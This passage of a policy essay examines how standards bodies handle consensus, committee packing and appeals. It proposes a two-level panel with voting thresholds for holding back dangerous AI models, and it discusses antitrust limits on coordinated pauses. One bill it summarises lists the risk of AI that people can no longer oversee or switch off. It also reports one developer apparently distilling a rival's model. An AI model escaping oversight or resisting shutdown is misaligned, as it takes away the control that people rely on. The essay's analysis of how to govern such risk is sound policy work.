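| ML-KEM alone, 2025–26 | Consensus and appeals | The working group's chairs | No, according to the IAB's ruling on adoption | Repeated reviews; a warning in the draft |
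| European AI standards, 2025 | Consensus | The boards of CEN and CENELEC | No, the boards authorized an exception | Legislators later postponed the duties that had made the work urgent |
| Bird flu papers, 2012 | Due process | NIH officials | Not established | NIH rejected the complaint |
| Export order, June 2026 | Openness and due process | The Commerce Department | No court ruled on it | The department eased the order, and the models returned after 19 days |

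Only two of the nine cases include a clear breach of the rules, and in neither was the breach the main problem. In Sweden, one person's extra votes could hardly have changed a result of 25 to 6, but the votes of more than 20 late joiners could have. An auditor who checked only for compliance would have caught the double voting but not the recruitment of the late joiners. ISO's missing text was a more serious breach, but critics objected at least as much to the five-day meeting, which followed a procedure that the delegates had approved.

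The remedies that changed anything came late, and mostly from outside the standards body. The Supreme Court ruled in Hydrolevel's case eleven years after the letter, and in Carlon's eight years after the vote. NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG six years after the public warning about it.

### Recruited voters and convenient categories

Packing a committee can be cheap. The steel companies in Allied Tube spent more than $100,000 on the voters they recruited, while the jury put one competitor's lost profits at $3.8 million. A seat on the Swedish committee cost about $2,000 plus a membership fee. Recruitment is therefore tempting wherever a vote is likely to be close, new members can vote almost at once and nobody limits how many can come from one side.

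ANSI's balance rule is a reasonable defense against packing a vote, because the steel industry's recruits would all belong to the same interest category, which could hold at most a third of the seats on a safety committee. The rule would not have helped at ISO, where each country has one vote regardless of why it joined.

A body can manipulate the balance rule by defining its interest categories to suit the outcome it wants. This risk is plausible, but none of the cases proves that anyone did it. The closest case is the lawsuit over cybersecurity testing standards, in which NSS Labs complained that security companies greatly outnumbered testers. In Europe, nobody can tell how many of the consultants on the AI committee should count as industry, because the consultants do not have to name their clients. Manipulated categories would be harder to detect than a packed meeting, since a body can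 choose its categories years before a disputed vote.

### Decisions outside the balanced committee

In Allied Tube, the balanced technical panel approved PVC conduit, but an annual meeting with no balance rule overturned the decision. In Hydrolevel, the decisive letter never went to the subcommittee. ASTM's drafting groups and the small group finishing Europe's AI standards raise a similar concern, because the group that chooses the wording need not be as balanced as the group that votes on it.

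Survey evidence from companies supports the idea that much of the influence on a standard comes before the vote. In *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) report their 2001–2002 survey of standards managers and experts at manufacturers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It covered five industries, including chemicals, steel and medical devices, and drew 1,385 responses, a rate of 32 percent. When asked what helped them influence an ISO or IEC standard, 73 percent of American firms and 79 percent of European ones rated early involvement as important or very important, a much higher share than for any other reason.

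Early involvement matters because ISO and IEC committees settle the scope of a standard first and the details later, and they do not return to a finished stage unless members reject the draft outright. The public enquiry is open to everyone and is the last chance to affect the content, but most of the choices have been made by then. By that stage, 83 percent of European firms typically knew about a new standard that would affect them, compared with fewer than 70 percent of American firms.

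Büthe and Mattli attribute the gap between American and European firms to how their countries organize standards work. A European country usually has one national body, which passes on news and works out a common position, while American standards bodies compete with one another and tend to share information only with their own members. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), a summary of their book *New Global Rulers*, they report that American interests usually prevail in accounting standards because the American institutions in finance are the well-coordinated ones. If national economic power explained the gap, the same side should have the advantage in both fields.

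Managers who answered the survey may have overestimated their own influence, and two-thirds of those approached did not answer. The survey covered only firms, so it cannot show how consumers fared. Once Büthe and Mattli had allowed for other factors, a firm's size had no effect on how often it took part, which seems to count against the idea that money buys influence. But those factors included earlier committee service and dependence on exports, which are probably more common among large firms, so small firms may still take part less often overall.

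ANSI's Scott Cooper disputed the book in a 2012 email to Columbia law professor Peter Strauss (in the thread *RE: Peter Strauss*; Bremer, 2014). Cooper wrote that ANSI interns had once looked through about 4,000 votes and found that American and European votes were strongly correlated. This is some evidence that Europeans do not vote as a bloc against the United States. But it does not answer the point about early influence, because a country that lost an argument over the first draft may still vote for the finished standard.

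Companies also prepare their positions in groups that no balance rule covers. In *Competing Through Cooperation*, Leiponen (2006) found that firms contributed significantly more to the work of 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile phone standards, if they also took part in outside technical consortia. Joining a consortium isn't improper, but a committee with balanced seats may receive proposals that a few large companies have already agreed on elsewhere.

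### Who can afford to lead

The chair of a working group often decides whether it has reached consensus, so the post is valuable to the chair's employer. In *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, Baron and Kanevskaia (2021) asked whether people become chairs because of who they are or whom they work for. They collected 310,685 attendance records for 43,209 people at 3GPP, where delegates represent member organizations, and at the IETF, where people take part as individuals. They compared the chairs with other attendees, focusing on the 20 organizations that attended most.

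| Share from the 20 most active organizations, 2014–2017 | Attendees | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3GPP | 52% | 82% |
| IETF | 20% | 37% |

These figures suggest that large companies dominate the leadership, but the chairs were also much more experienced than other attendees. IETF chairs had written an average of 12 of the IETF's published documents, compared with 2 for attendees as a whole. When Baron and Kanevskaia controlled for experience and technical expertise, the advantage of working for a leading company shrank. The remaining advantage was not statistically significant at 3GPP, but at the IETF, employees of the five most active companies were still more likely to become chairs.

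This is surprising because the IETF, unlike 3GPP, treats people as individuals. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that 3GPP's explicit attention to balance may encourage appointments on merit. 3GPP working groups elect their chairs, for example, but successive chairs normally cannot come from the same region or group of companies. The IETF has no such rule. The explanation is plausible but uncertain, since the two organizations differ in many other ways. The analysis of 3GPP also covered only 110 appointments, compared with 585 at the IETF, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

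Experience also depends partly on money, because an engineer who has attended a hundred meetings usually had an employer willing to pay for them. Baron and Kanevskaia acknowledge that some of what they measured as individual merit may come from the employer, though they point out that people keep that merit when they change jobs. Their research center has received funding from Qualcomm, one of the five most active companies, and from Intel.

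A company can also hire people who already have the experience. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) reports that the Chinese company Huawei recruited far more people with a record in standards work than any other company. In recent years it also had the most attendees at 3GPP, the IETF and the group that writes Wi-Fi standards. Like other large companies, it had more than its share of chairs, although Chinese participants as a whole had less than theirs. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), China increased its leadership positions at ISO and the IEC between five and 17 times over a few decades. Such counts measure how hard a country or company has worked to be present, but they cannot show that its chairs favored it.

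Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of an AI committee. The count of 143 members of Europe's JTC 21 records employers but not attendance, leadership or whose proposals survived. The most relevant recent research, Bjørkholt's *The Politics of International Standardization* (2025), covers ISO as a whole. It uses a database of ISO's work and finds that political, economic and strategic factors drive that work, despite its technical language. It also argues that bodies like ISO increasingly need to justify themselves in democratic terms as they move into social questions. AI committees that define unfair treatment or unacceptable danger are already in that position.

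### Commercial stakes, delay and exceptions

Consensus takes longer when more money depends on the result. Simcoe measured this delay at the IETF in *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012), using 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups between 1993 and 2003. During this period, the IETF changed from a largely academic community into one where companies had much to gain or lose.

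In Simcoe's bargaining model, some delay is useful because the technology improves while the committee talks. Delay becomes excessive if each company profits from having its own design chosen and the winner has no cheap way to compensate the losers, because the losers then have a reason to keep arguing after the best time to stop.

To measure the commercial stakes, Simcoe used what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on a group's mailing list that belonged to companies or other private organizations. Complex technologies might both attract companies and take longer to finish, so he used the IETF's informational and experimental documents as a control group. These go through the same process but do not become standards, so companies have less reason to fight over them. If commercial participation slowed standards more than it slowed these documents, the difference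 was probably due to conflict over who would benefit.

Simcoe estimates that each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time needed for a standard, relative to documents outside the standards category. Private-sector participation grew by about 30 points in the 1990s, which implies a delay of 234 days, or about eight months. The average standard took 774 days. The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The estimate falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares documents from the same working group, and rises to 12.3 when he allows for the possibility that authors moved controversial drafts out of the standards category.

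The recent dispute over ML-KEM shows a weakness in the control group, since that document was informational and still needed three last calls. Simcoe notes that conflict over such documents would make his estimate too low, so the main finding still holds. A more important limit is that he measured delay but not the quality of the standards, and some of the eight months may have been spent improving them.

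The effect was largest where innovation was fastest, in protocols close to applications. If AI standards follow the same pattern, their committees are likely to face long delays, which create pressure to suspend the procedure. CEN and CENELEC dropped a vote to save time, and the Geneva meeting on Office Open XML left hundreds of responses to a written ballot. The Commerce Department acted without publishing any reasons. In each case, the people who controlled the timetable also decided which safeguard was too slow. They may sometimes be right, but the safeguards they drop tend to be those that help objectors, who have no say in the decision.

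### The case for the defense

Defenders of private standards bodies can reasonably reply that these cases are famous because something went wrong. By the time the Supreme Court ruled in Hydrolevel, ASME was receiving 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about its boiler code, and the case concerned one of its replies. The Office Open XML dispute centered on one subcommittee, at a time when ISO had more than 500 subcommittees and about 2,400 working groups. Most of these groups write standards for things like screws and shipping containers without attracting public attention.

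The safeguards also sometimes worked. Office Open XML failed its first international vote even though nine of the eleven newcomers supported it. The IETF's chairs declared that the first last call on ML-KEM had failed and asked for changes. According to Baron and Kanevskaia, participants have challenged the impartiality of IETF chairs several times, and the appeal bodies have never found a conflict of interest over a chair's employer.

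Concern about Chinese influence provides another test of the procedures, because American companies have a strong incentive to report cheating. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examined comments from 15 private-sector organizations in the United States, most of them industry associations. Only three said that Chinese participants were unfairly influencing procedures at international standards bodies. Most thought the government should help American companies take part, for instance with subsidies, rather than change the rules. These organizations know the committees well, but their members are among the most powerful participants and may be slow to notice problems that affect smaller groups.

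The defense is right that a collection of disputes cannot show how often procedures fail, but that does not mean the unnoticed cases were sound. The public learned who had helped write the Hydrolevel letter only because he testified to a Senate subcommittee, and NIST abandoned Dual_EC_DRBG only after a leak. Other abuses may have stayed secret. The cases do show how procedures can fail, and a new body can guard against a known kind of failure without knowing how common it is.

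### What appeal rates can show

A better answer would compare the number of standards a body approves with the number of appeals filed and won. ANSI does not appear to publish these figures together, but the number of approvals can be roughly estimated. There are more than 14,000 American National Standards, which normally need revision or reaffirmation within five years and expire after ten. Not counting new standards, ANSI would process about 2,800 a year if every body kept to the five-year schedule, or 1,400 if every body waited the full ten years.

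The number of appeals is harder to find. In a 2012 email thread, Strauss asked ANSI for data on "returns and return rates" at its Board of Standards Review, presumably meaning the standards that the board sends back. Cooper replied that it was "not that easy" to find the resources to answer quickly and accurately, and offered a discussion with ANSI's experts instead. ANSI reported gross receipts of $98.8 million in a later tax filing, so it should be able to afford an annual count.

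Even a very low appeal rate would be difficult to interpret. Suppose that ANSI approved 2,000 standards in a year and received 10 appeals. There might have been 10 serious breaches of procedure that each led to an appeal, or just as easily 100, with one victim in ten appealing.

A count of appeals at ANSI would leave out some grievances. Many people with a grievance may never appeal, because ANSI's rules favor objectors who reply on time and can prove harm. Appellants must normally go to the standards body first, and other disputes end there because the body corrected its mistake or the objector ran out of money.

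The figures would also be little help in judging the quality of the standards, which ANSI's approval process does not evaluate. Even a large number of bad smoke tests could lead to no appeals.

A low success rate is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that most complaints are weak or that the reviewers defer too much to their own organization. In all four cases where someone asked internal reviewers at a private standards body to reverse a disputed result, the reviewers let it stand. ASME's committee cleared its officials, the NFPA's board turned down Carlon, ISO and the IEC rejected four appeals, and the IETF upheld its chairs. Courts later ruled for Hydrolevel and Carlon. These cases are a reason not to treat a failed internal appeal as proof that the process was fair, although four well-known disputes cannot establish a general rate.

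A body can have a high appeal rate without behaving badly, since appeals may be cheap there or one determined person may file several. A low rate would be reassuring only if objectors knew their rights, could afford to use them and sometimes won. Random audits would be better evidence, because they do not depend on anyone complaining. ANSI already audits standards bodies. If it chose some projects at random and published how many had unanswered objections or unbalanced committees, outsiders could estimate how often its procedures fail.

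## Adapting the procedures to decisions on withholding AI capabilities

A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights cannot take them back, unlike a standards body, which can correct a poor smoke test in the next edition. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but by then others may have trained their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the White House official Michael Kratsios has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable model in this way to develop Kimi K3.

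Withholding a model is easier to reverse than releasing it, because the developer can still release it later. Delay can also do harm, since a hospital may go without a tool that would have found its security flaws before an attacker did. But a mistaken delay usually does less lasting harm than a mistaken release, which is a reason to make delaying easier than releasing. At present delaying is harder, because any AI developer can go ahead with a release when developers cannot agree, whereas a standards committee that cannot agree leaves things as they are.

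### What remains of the five requirements

The process can stay open to the public for general rules, though not for most individual cases. Anyone could comment on a rule requiring review of models that can break into hospital systems, but only people with security clearance could see how a particular model did it. The public could still learn that a decision had been made, who made it, what kind of danger it concerned and when it would end. Those facts would rarely help an attacker, and publishing them would improve on the government's reported practice of turning back unreleased models without announcing it.

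A panel small enough to meet at a day's notice cannot include every interest, so the balance requirement has to apply to the body that appoints it. The US government also decides who gets a security clearance, so it could shape the panel by refusing clearance to its critics. The appointing body could at least publish how many of its candidates the government had turned down.

Consensus is the hardest requirement to adapt to urgent decisions. ANSI's procedure gives members time to read one another's objections and change their votes, but a panel with two days to decide can do little more than hear both sides and vote. The panel therefore needs a fixed voting threshold, which should depend on whether wrongly withholding a capability or wrongly releasing it would be harder to undo.

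Due process is easier to adapt, because a developer can receive notice, see the evidence against its model and respond within a few days. Secrecy is seldom an obstacle, because the developer usually knows more than anyone about what its model can do. In an emergency, the panel could act first and hold the hearing within a week.

Appeals need to be broader than ANSI's and cover the facts as well as the procedure, as they do at FINRA. A mistake in a standard can be corrected in the next edition, but a decision about a model has no next edition. The developer should also have to wait a few days after the panel clears a model before releasing it, because winning an appeal does little good for the people at risk if the model is already on sale.

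### How much a vote can reduce the risk

Suppose that five developers each have a similar model that is too dangerous to release. Each independently assesses whether the model is safe, with a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is. If any one of them may release, the model is withheld only if all five judge correctly. The probability of that is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, so the chance of release is about 41 percent. If at least three must agree before anyone releases, at least three must make the same mistake, and the chance of release falls to about 0.9 percent.

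Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the underlying problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the person most optimistic about it in effect decides for all, and that person has often made the largest error. This can happen even if everyone means well. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Bostrom and colleagues recommended that people in this position be less ready to act alone, for instance by following the majority's view.

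A stricter voting rule also blocks more safe models. The table assumes that each developer has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous.

| Votes needed to release | Chance a dangerous model gets out | Chance a safe model stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

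In the last row, the curse works in reverse because the most pessimistic developer decides. The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. If 5 models in 100 were dangerous, requiring three votes instead of one would prevent about two dangerous releases and block five or six safe models. That would be worthwhile if a dangerous release did more than about three times as much harm as blocking a safe model, which seems likely if a block lasts for weeks and a release is permanent.

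The 0.9 percent figure is too low because developers would not make mistakes independently. They use similar tests, hire similar people and are all under pressure to earn revenue. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that all five rely on the same faulty test and wrongly pass the model, and that separate mistakes account for the rest of each developer's 10 percent. The three-vote rule would then let the model through about 5 percent of the time, roughly six times the earlier estimate. Adding a different test might reduce this risk, but adding more voters who relied on the same test would not.

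The rule also has no effect on developers outside the group. If a sixth developer had a similar model and the same error rate, and could release without the group's approval, the chance of release would be about 11 percent. With two such developers, it would be about 20 percent. A vote is therefore most useful while few companies can build the model, and that period may be short. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, director of the industry group Frontier Model Forum, testified that foreign developers now match American capabilities in four to six months.

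### Emergency procedures that standards bodies already have

Standards bodies sometimes need a rule sooner than their ordinary procedure can produce one. ANSI lets them issue a provisional standard after a ballot of at least two weeks, followed by at least one week in which members can read one another's comments and change their votes. The standards body does not have to resolve those comments or hear an appeal, but it must publish the circumstances that justify the haste, label the standard as provisional and begin the full procedure within 45 days.

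The NFPA can change a code between editions through a tentative interim amendment, which is tentative because it has not been through the full usual process. Committee members vote separately on whether the amendment is technically right and whether the matter is an emergency. If all members of a 12-person committee vote, nine must say yes to each question. In one case, the NFPA sent a committee a ballot on both questions while the public had until July 12 to comment on the amendment (NFPA, 2023).

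The exception to the 60-day comment period in the WTO's Code of Good Practice is simpler and covers urgent problems of safety, health or the environment.

| | ANSI provisional standard | NFPA tentative interim amendment | WTO exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Circumstances that the body must publish | A vote that the matter is an emergency | An urgent problem of safety, health or the environment |
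| Threshold | Two-thirds of those voting | Three-fourths, on both questions | None |
| Appeal | None required, but anyone harmed can request withdrawal | Within five days | Not specified |
| Expiry | Two years at most | The next edition of the code | None, since it only shortens the comment period |

The NFPA's separate vote on urgency is probably the most useful of these tools for AI. People who favor a measure have a reason to call it urgent, and with a second question they have to defend that claim on its own. A member can also support an amendment but think it should go through the ordinary process.

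None of these procedures is fast enough for a decision about a single model. Three weeks is quick for a standard, but it would use up most of the 30 days that Hassabis proposed for reviewing a model. The procedures could work well for setting general criteria, though. If researchers discovered a new kind of attack, a standards body could adopt a provisional threshold within a month and then give everyone a proper chance to dispute it.

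### A two-level design

Setting the criteria and deciding on individual models could have separate procedures, as standards and product tests do. A balanced body would adopt the criteria in public. The criteria would specify which capabilities to test for, what result triggers a review, how long before release a developer must submit a model, and which restrictions are available. ANSI's rules could apply almost unchanged, as long as all AI developers belonged to one interest category with at most a third of the seats.

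A small panel with security clearance would decide individual cases. It could impose a hold, meaning a temporary ban on general release, under rules like these:

- The balanced body appoints a pool of about 20 people who have no financial ties to developers. Seven of them, drawn by lot, hear each case.
- Three votes out of seven are enough for a first hold of 30 days. Each extension, of up to 90 days, needs five.
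- Every hold uses the least restrictive measure that would work, comes with written reasons and ends automatically.
- The panel publishes a short notice the next day and its full reasons after a year. Keeping a passage secret for longer takes five votes.
- The developer can appeal to three other members of the pool. So can a permanent advocate for people whom the model might harm, including when the panel decides against a hold.
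- A developer waits three days after the panel clears a model or declines to extend a hold.

The two thresholds make a short delay easy and a long one difficult. With the error rates used above, and assuming independent mistakes, the panel would fail to hold about 0.02 percent of dangerous models at the first vote and would impose a needless 30-day delay on 15 percent of the safe models it reviewed. At the first extension, it would wrongly withhold about 0.5 percent of safe models and release 2.6 percent of dangerous ones. The real error rates would be worse, because all seven members would see the same evidence.

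These rules would have prevented some of the abuses in earlier cases. They would have barred Hardin from ruling on Hydrolevel's device after he helped a competitor write the question, and drawing the panel by lot would have stopped anyone from recruiting 230 voters. A company might still try to influence how the pool is chosen, years before any case that mattered to it.

The design is weaker in a case like Dual_EC_DRBG, where an intelligence agency held the important evidence. One remedy would be to accept the agency's word for the first 30 days of withholding, but to require the panel's own experts to examine the evidence before any extension.

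### One model, day by day

The table follows an invented model that is good at finding security flaws in hospital software.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer submits the model and plans to release it on day 11. |
| 4 | Testers report that it broke into 9 of 20 simulated hospital systems. The published criterion calls for a review at 5. |
| 5 | The panel forms, and the developer and the advocate receive the evidence. |
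| 7 | After a hearing, the panel votes 4 to 3 to hold the model until day 37. Large makers of hospital software may use it to repair 17 flaws it has found. |
| 8 | A public notice gives the vote, the kind of danger and the end date. |
| 10 | The developer appeals, arguing that a filter for hacking requests would be enough. The advocate appeals because companies that supply small clinics have no access. |
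| 14 | The appeal members reject the filter, which testers have bypassed, but give the suppliers access. |
| 31 | Software makers have repaired 14 of the 17 flaws. The developer submits a better filter. |
| 34 | Four members vote to extend the hold and three vote against. The extension needed five votes, so it fails. The advocate has three days to appeal and decides not to. |
| 37 | The hold ends, and the developer releases the model with the new filter. |
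| 372 | The panel publishes its full reasons. |

The developer loses 26 days, but gets a hearing within a week and a ruling on its appeal a week later. The low threshold for the first hold is decisive, because under the two-thirds rule that ANSI gives as an example, a vote of 4 to 3 would have failed and the model would have gone on sale on day 11 with all 17 flaws unfixed.

The vote on day 34 is harder to defend. If an attacker used one of the three remaining flaws on day 40, people would ask why a minority had been able to end the hold. Requiring only a simple majority to extend the hold would have avoided this, but the same four cautious members could then have kept the model off the market indefinitely. Neither rule is clearly right, and the balanced body should review the threshold once it has seen some cases.

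The procedure also depends on events outside the panel's control. If the developer had submitted the model the day before release, as Hassabis's proposal would allow, the panel would have had no test results to consider, so the criteria need to set a minimum time between submission and release. If a rival outside the system had released a similar model on day 20, the hold would have protected almost nobody, so the panel would need the power to end a hold early.

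### Antitrust protection for safety cooperation

Developers that agree to obey such a panel are agreeing to keep products off the market. The main argument for allowing this, given in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), is that competition may push developers into a "race to the bottom" on safety. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

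Felstead discusses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it, and other developers would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. A formal agreement to do this would carry much more legal risk than if each company decided separately. In an intermediate version, each company would sign a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

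The two-level panel resembles the version with an auditor. Limiting each hold to the model that the panel had examined would be legally safer, but a rival could then sell a similar model until the panel reviewed it. More generally, Felstead points out that verification and penalties for leaving make a pause effective but are also good evidence of an agreement that a court might find illegal.

In late 2024, the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, and in 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. In its comments, the International Center for Law & Economics quoted Anthropic as saying that clarity "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". The free-market think tank CEI asked for a safe harbor, meaning conduct that the agencies would not challenge. CEI's proposal would cover AI problems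 as ordinary as hallucinations, which seems too broad because a company could connect almost any product decision to them. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by August 2026.

Congress has considered a narrower exemption. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have let companies coordinate delays to reduce certain AI security risks if they first notified the Attorney General. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with two House members, introduced a bill with similar wording on July 23. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction would go. The bill covers six kinds of risk:

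- theft, distillation or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of the ability to oversee AI or turn it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the dangers above
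- weak protection against unauthorized access, if it creates one of these dangers or one of the four countries directs the access

If sued, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce such a risk. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risk worse. A Just Security article calls abuse of the exemption "highly unlikely", but its authors' organization advised the bill's sponsors. The safeguards it lists do not include a time limit on delays or a hearing for customers or people at risk. The bill also requires notice but not approval. Holds that expire and an advocate with a right to appeal would fill some of these gaps.

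The politics have since become more difficult. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep out competitors, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. His suspicion is reasonable, because the leading developers would profit from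 a slowdown that preserved their lead, but the two requests are compatible, since a company might want permission to coordinate until regulation arrives.

The companies also face a private lawsuit. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a claim that the four coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The best argument for legislation is that guidance from federal agencies would not prevent suits like this one, because the agencies can promise only that they themselves will not sue.

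For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists whether competitors that slow the release of AI for safety reasons need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought it would help to have guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. One suggested that a standards organization might deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that the Professional Engineers ruling may prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

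According to Just Security, review letters often take months, which is too slow for a hold. But the founders of a two-level body could ask for a letter about the body's general rules before it heard any cases. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs, though a judge might give it some weight.

### Objections to the design

A secret hearing followed by a brief notice would give the public little way to judge any single decision. People would know that the panel had voted 4 to 3 but not whether the majority was right, and publishing the reasons a year later would do little for a company that had already lost its market. Over many cases, though, outsiders could learn, for example, how often the panel ruled against large developers or how many secret claims turned out to be wrong. They could also challenge the criteria at any time without seeing secret information. This is less openness than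 ANSI requires, but more than the public got from most of the withholding decisions of 2026.

The people affected are also impossible to list. ANSI's notices go to groups with a direct and material interest, whereas a model that attacks hospital software could harm any patient in any country. One advocate cannot represent all of them, and their interests conflict. A patient waiting for a new drug may want a model released when a hospital wants it withheld. The advocate could consult hospitals, consumer groups and foreign governments in advance about the kinds of danger the criteria cover. ANSI's requirement that appellants prove harm would have to be dropped, because potential victims of a future attack can show only that they are exposed to it. Representation would still be rough, and people outside the United States would probably be represented least.

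A developer could leave a voluntary body, most likely when a hold was about to cost it a great deal of money. If one of the five developers in the earlier example left and decided alone, the chance of a dangerous release would rise from 0.9 percent to about 10 percent. Contracts could keep existing holds in force after a member left, and large customers could refuse to buy models that had not been through review. Neither would stop a developer that planned ahead, and strong penalties for leaving would increase the antitrust risk. Without a law, the design does not adequately solve this problem.

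Some people will object that private organizations should not have this power at all. One of the Chamber's contributors preferred regulation before release to cooperation among developers, arguing that developers' conduct had shown that their incentives do not protect the public. A statute would also make the legal problem much smaller. Felstead notes that developers would not be conspiring if they obeyed a law that required them to stop at defined thresholds.

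The objection is right about who should have the final say, but a government also needs procedures. The Commerce Department had clear public authority in June but published no reasons and set no end date. Congress could combine public authority with the panel's procedures by having a public official confirm or reject each of the panel's holds within three days and letting a court hear the final appeal. Voters would then have someone to hold responsible. The official might give in to political pressure, for example to spare a favored company, but that would be harder to hide if the panel's vote was already public.
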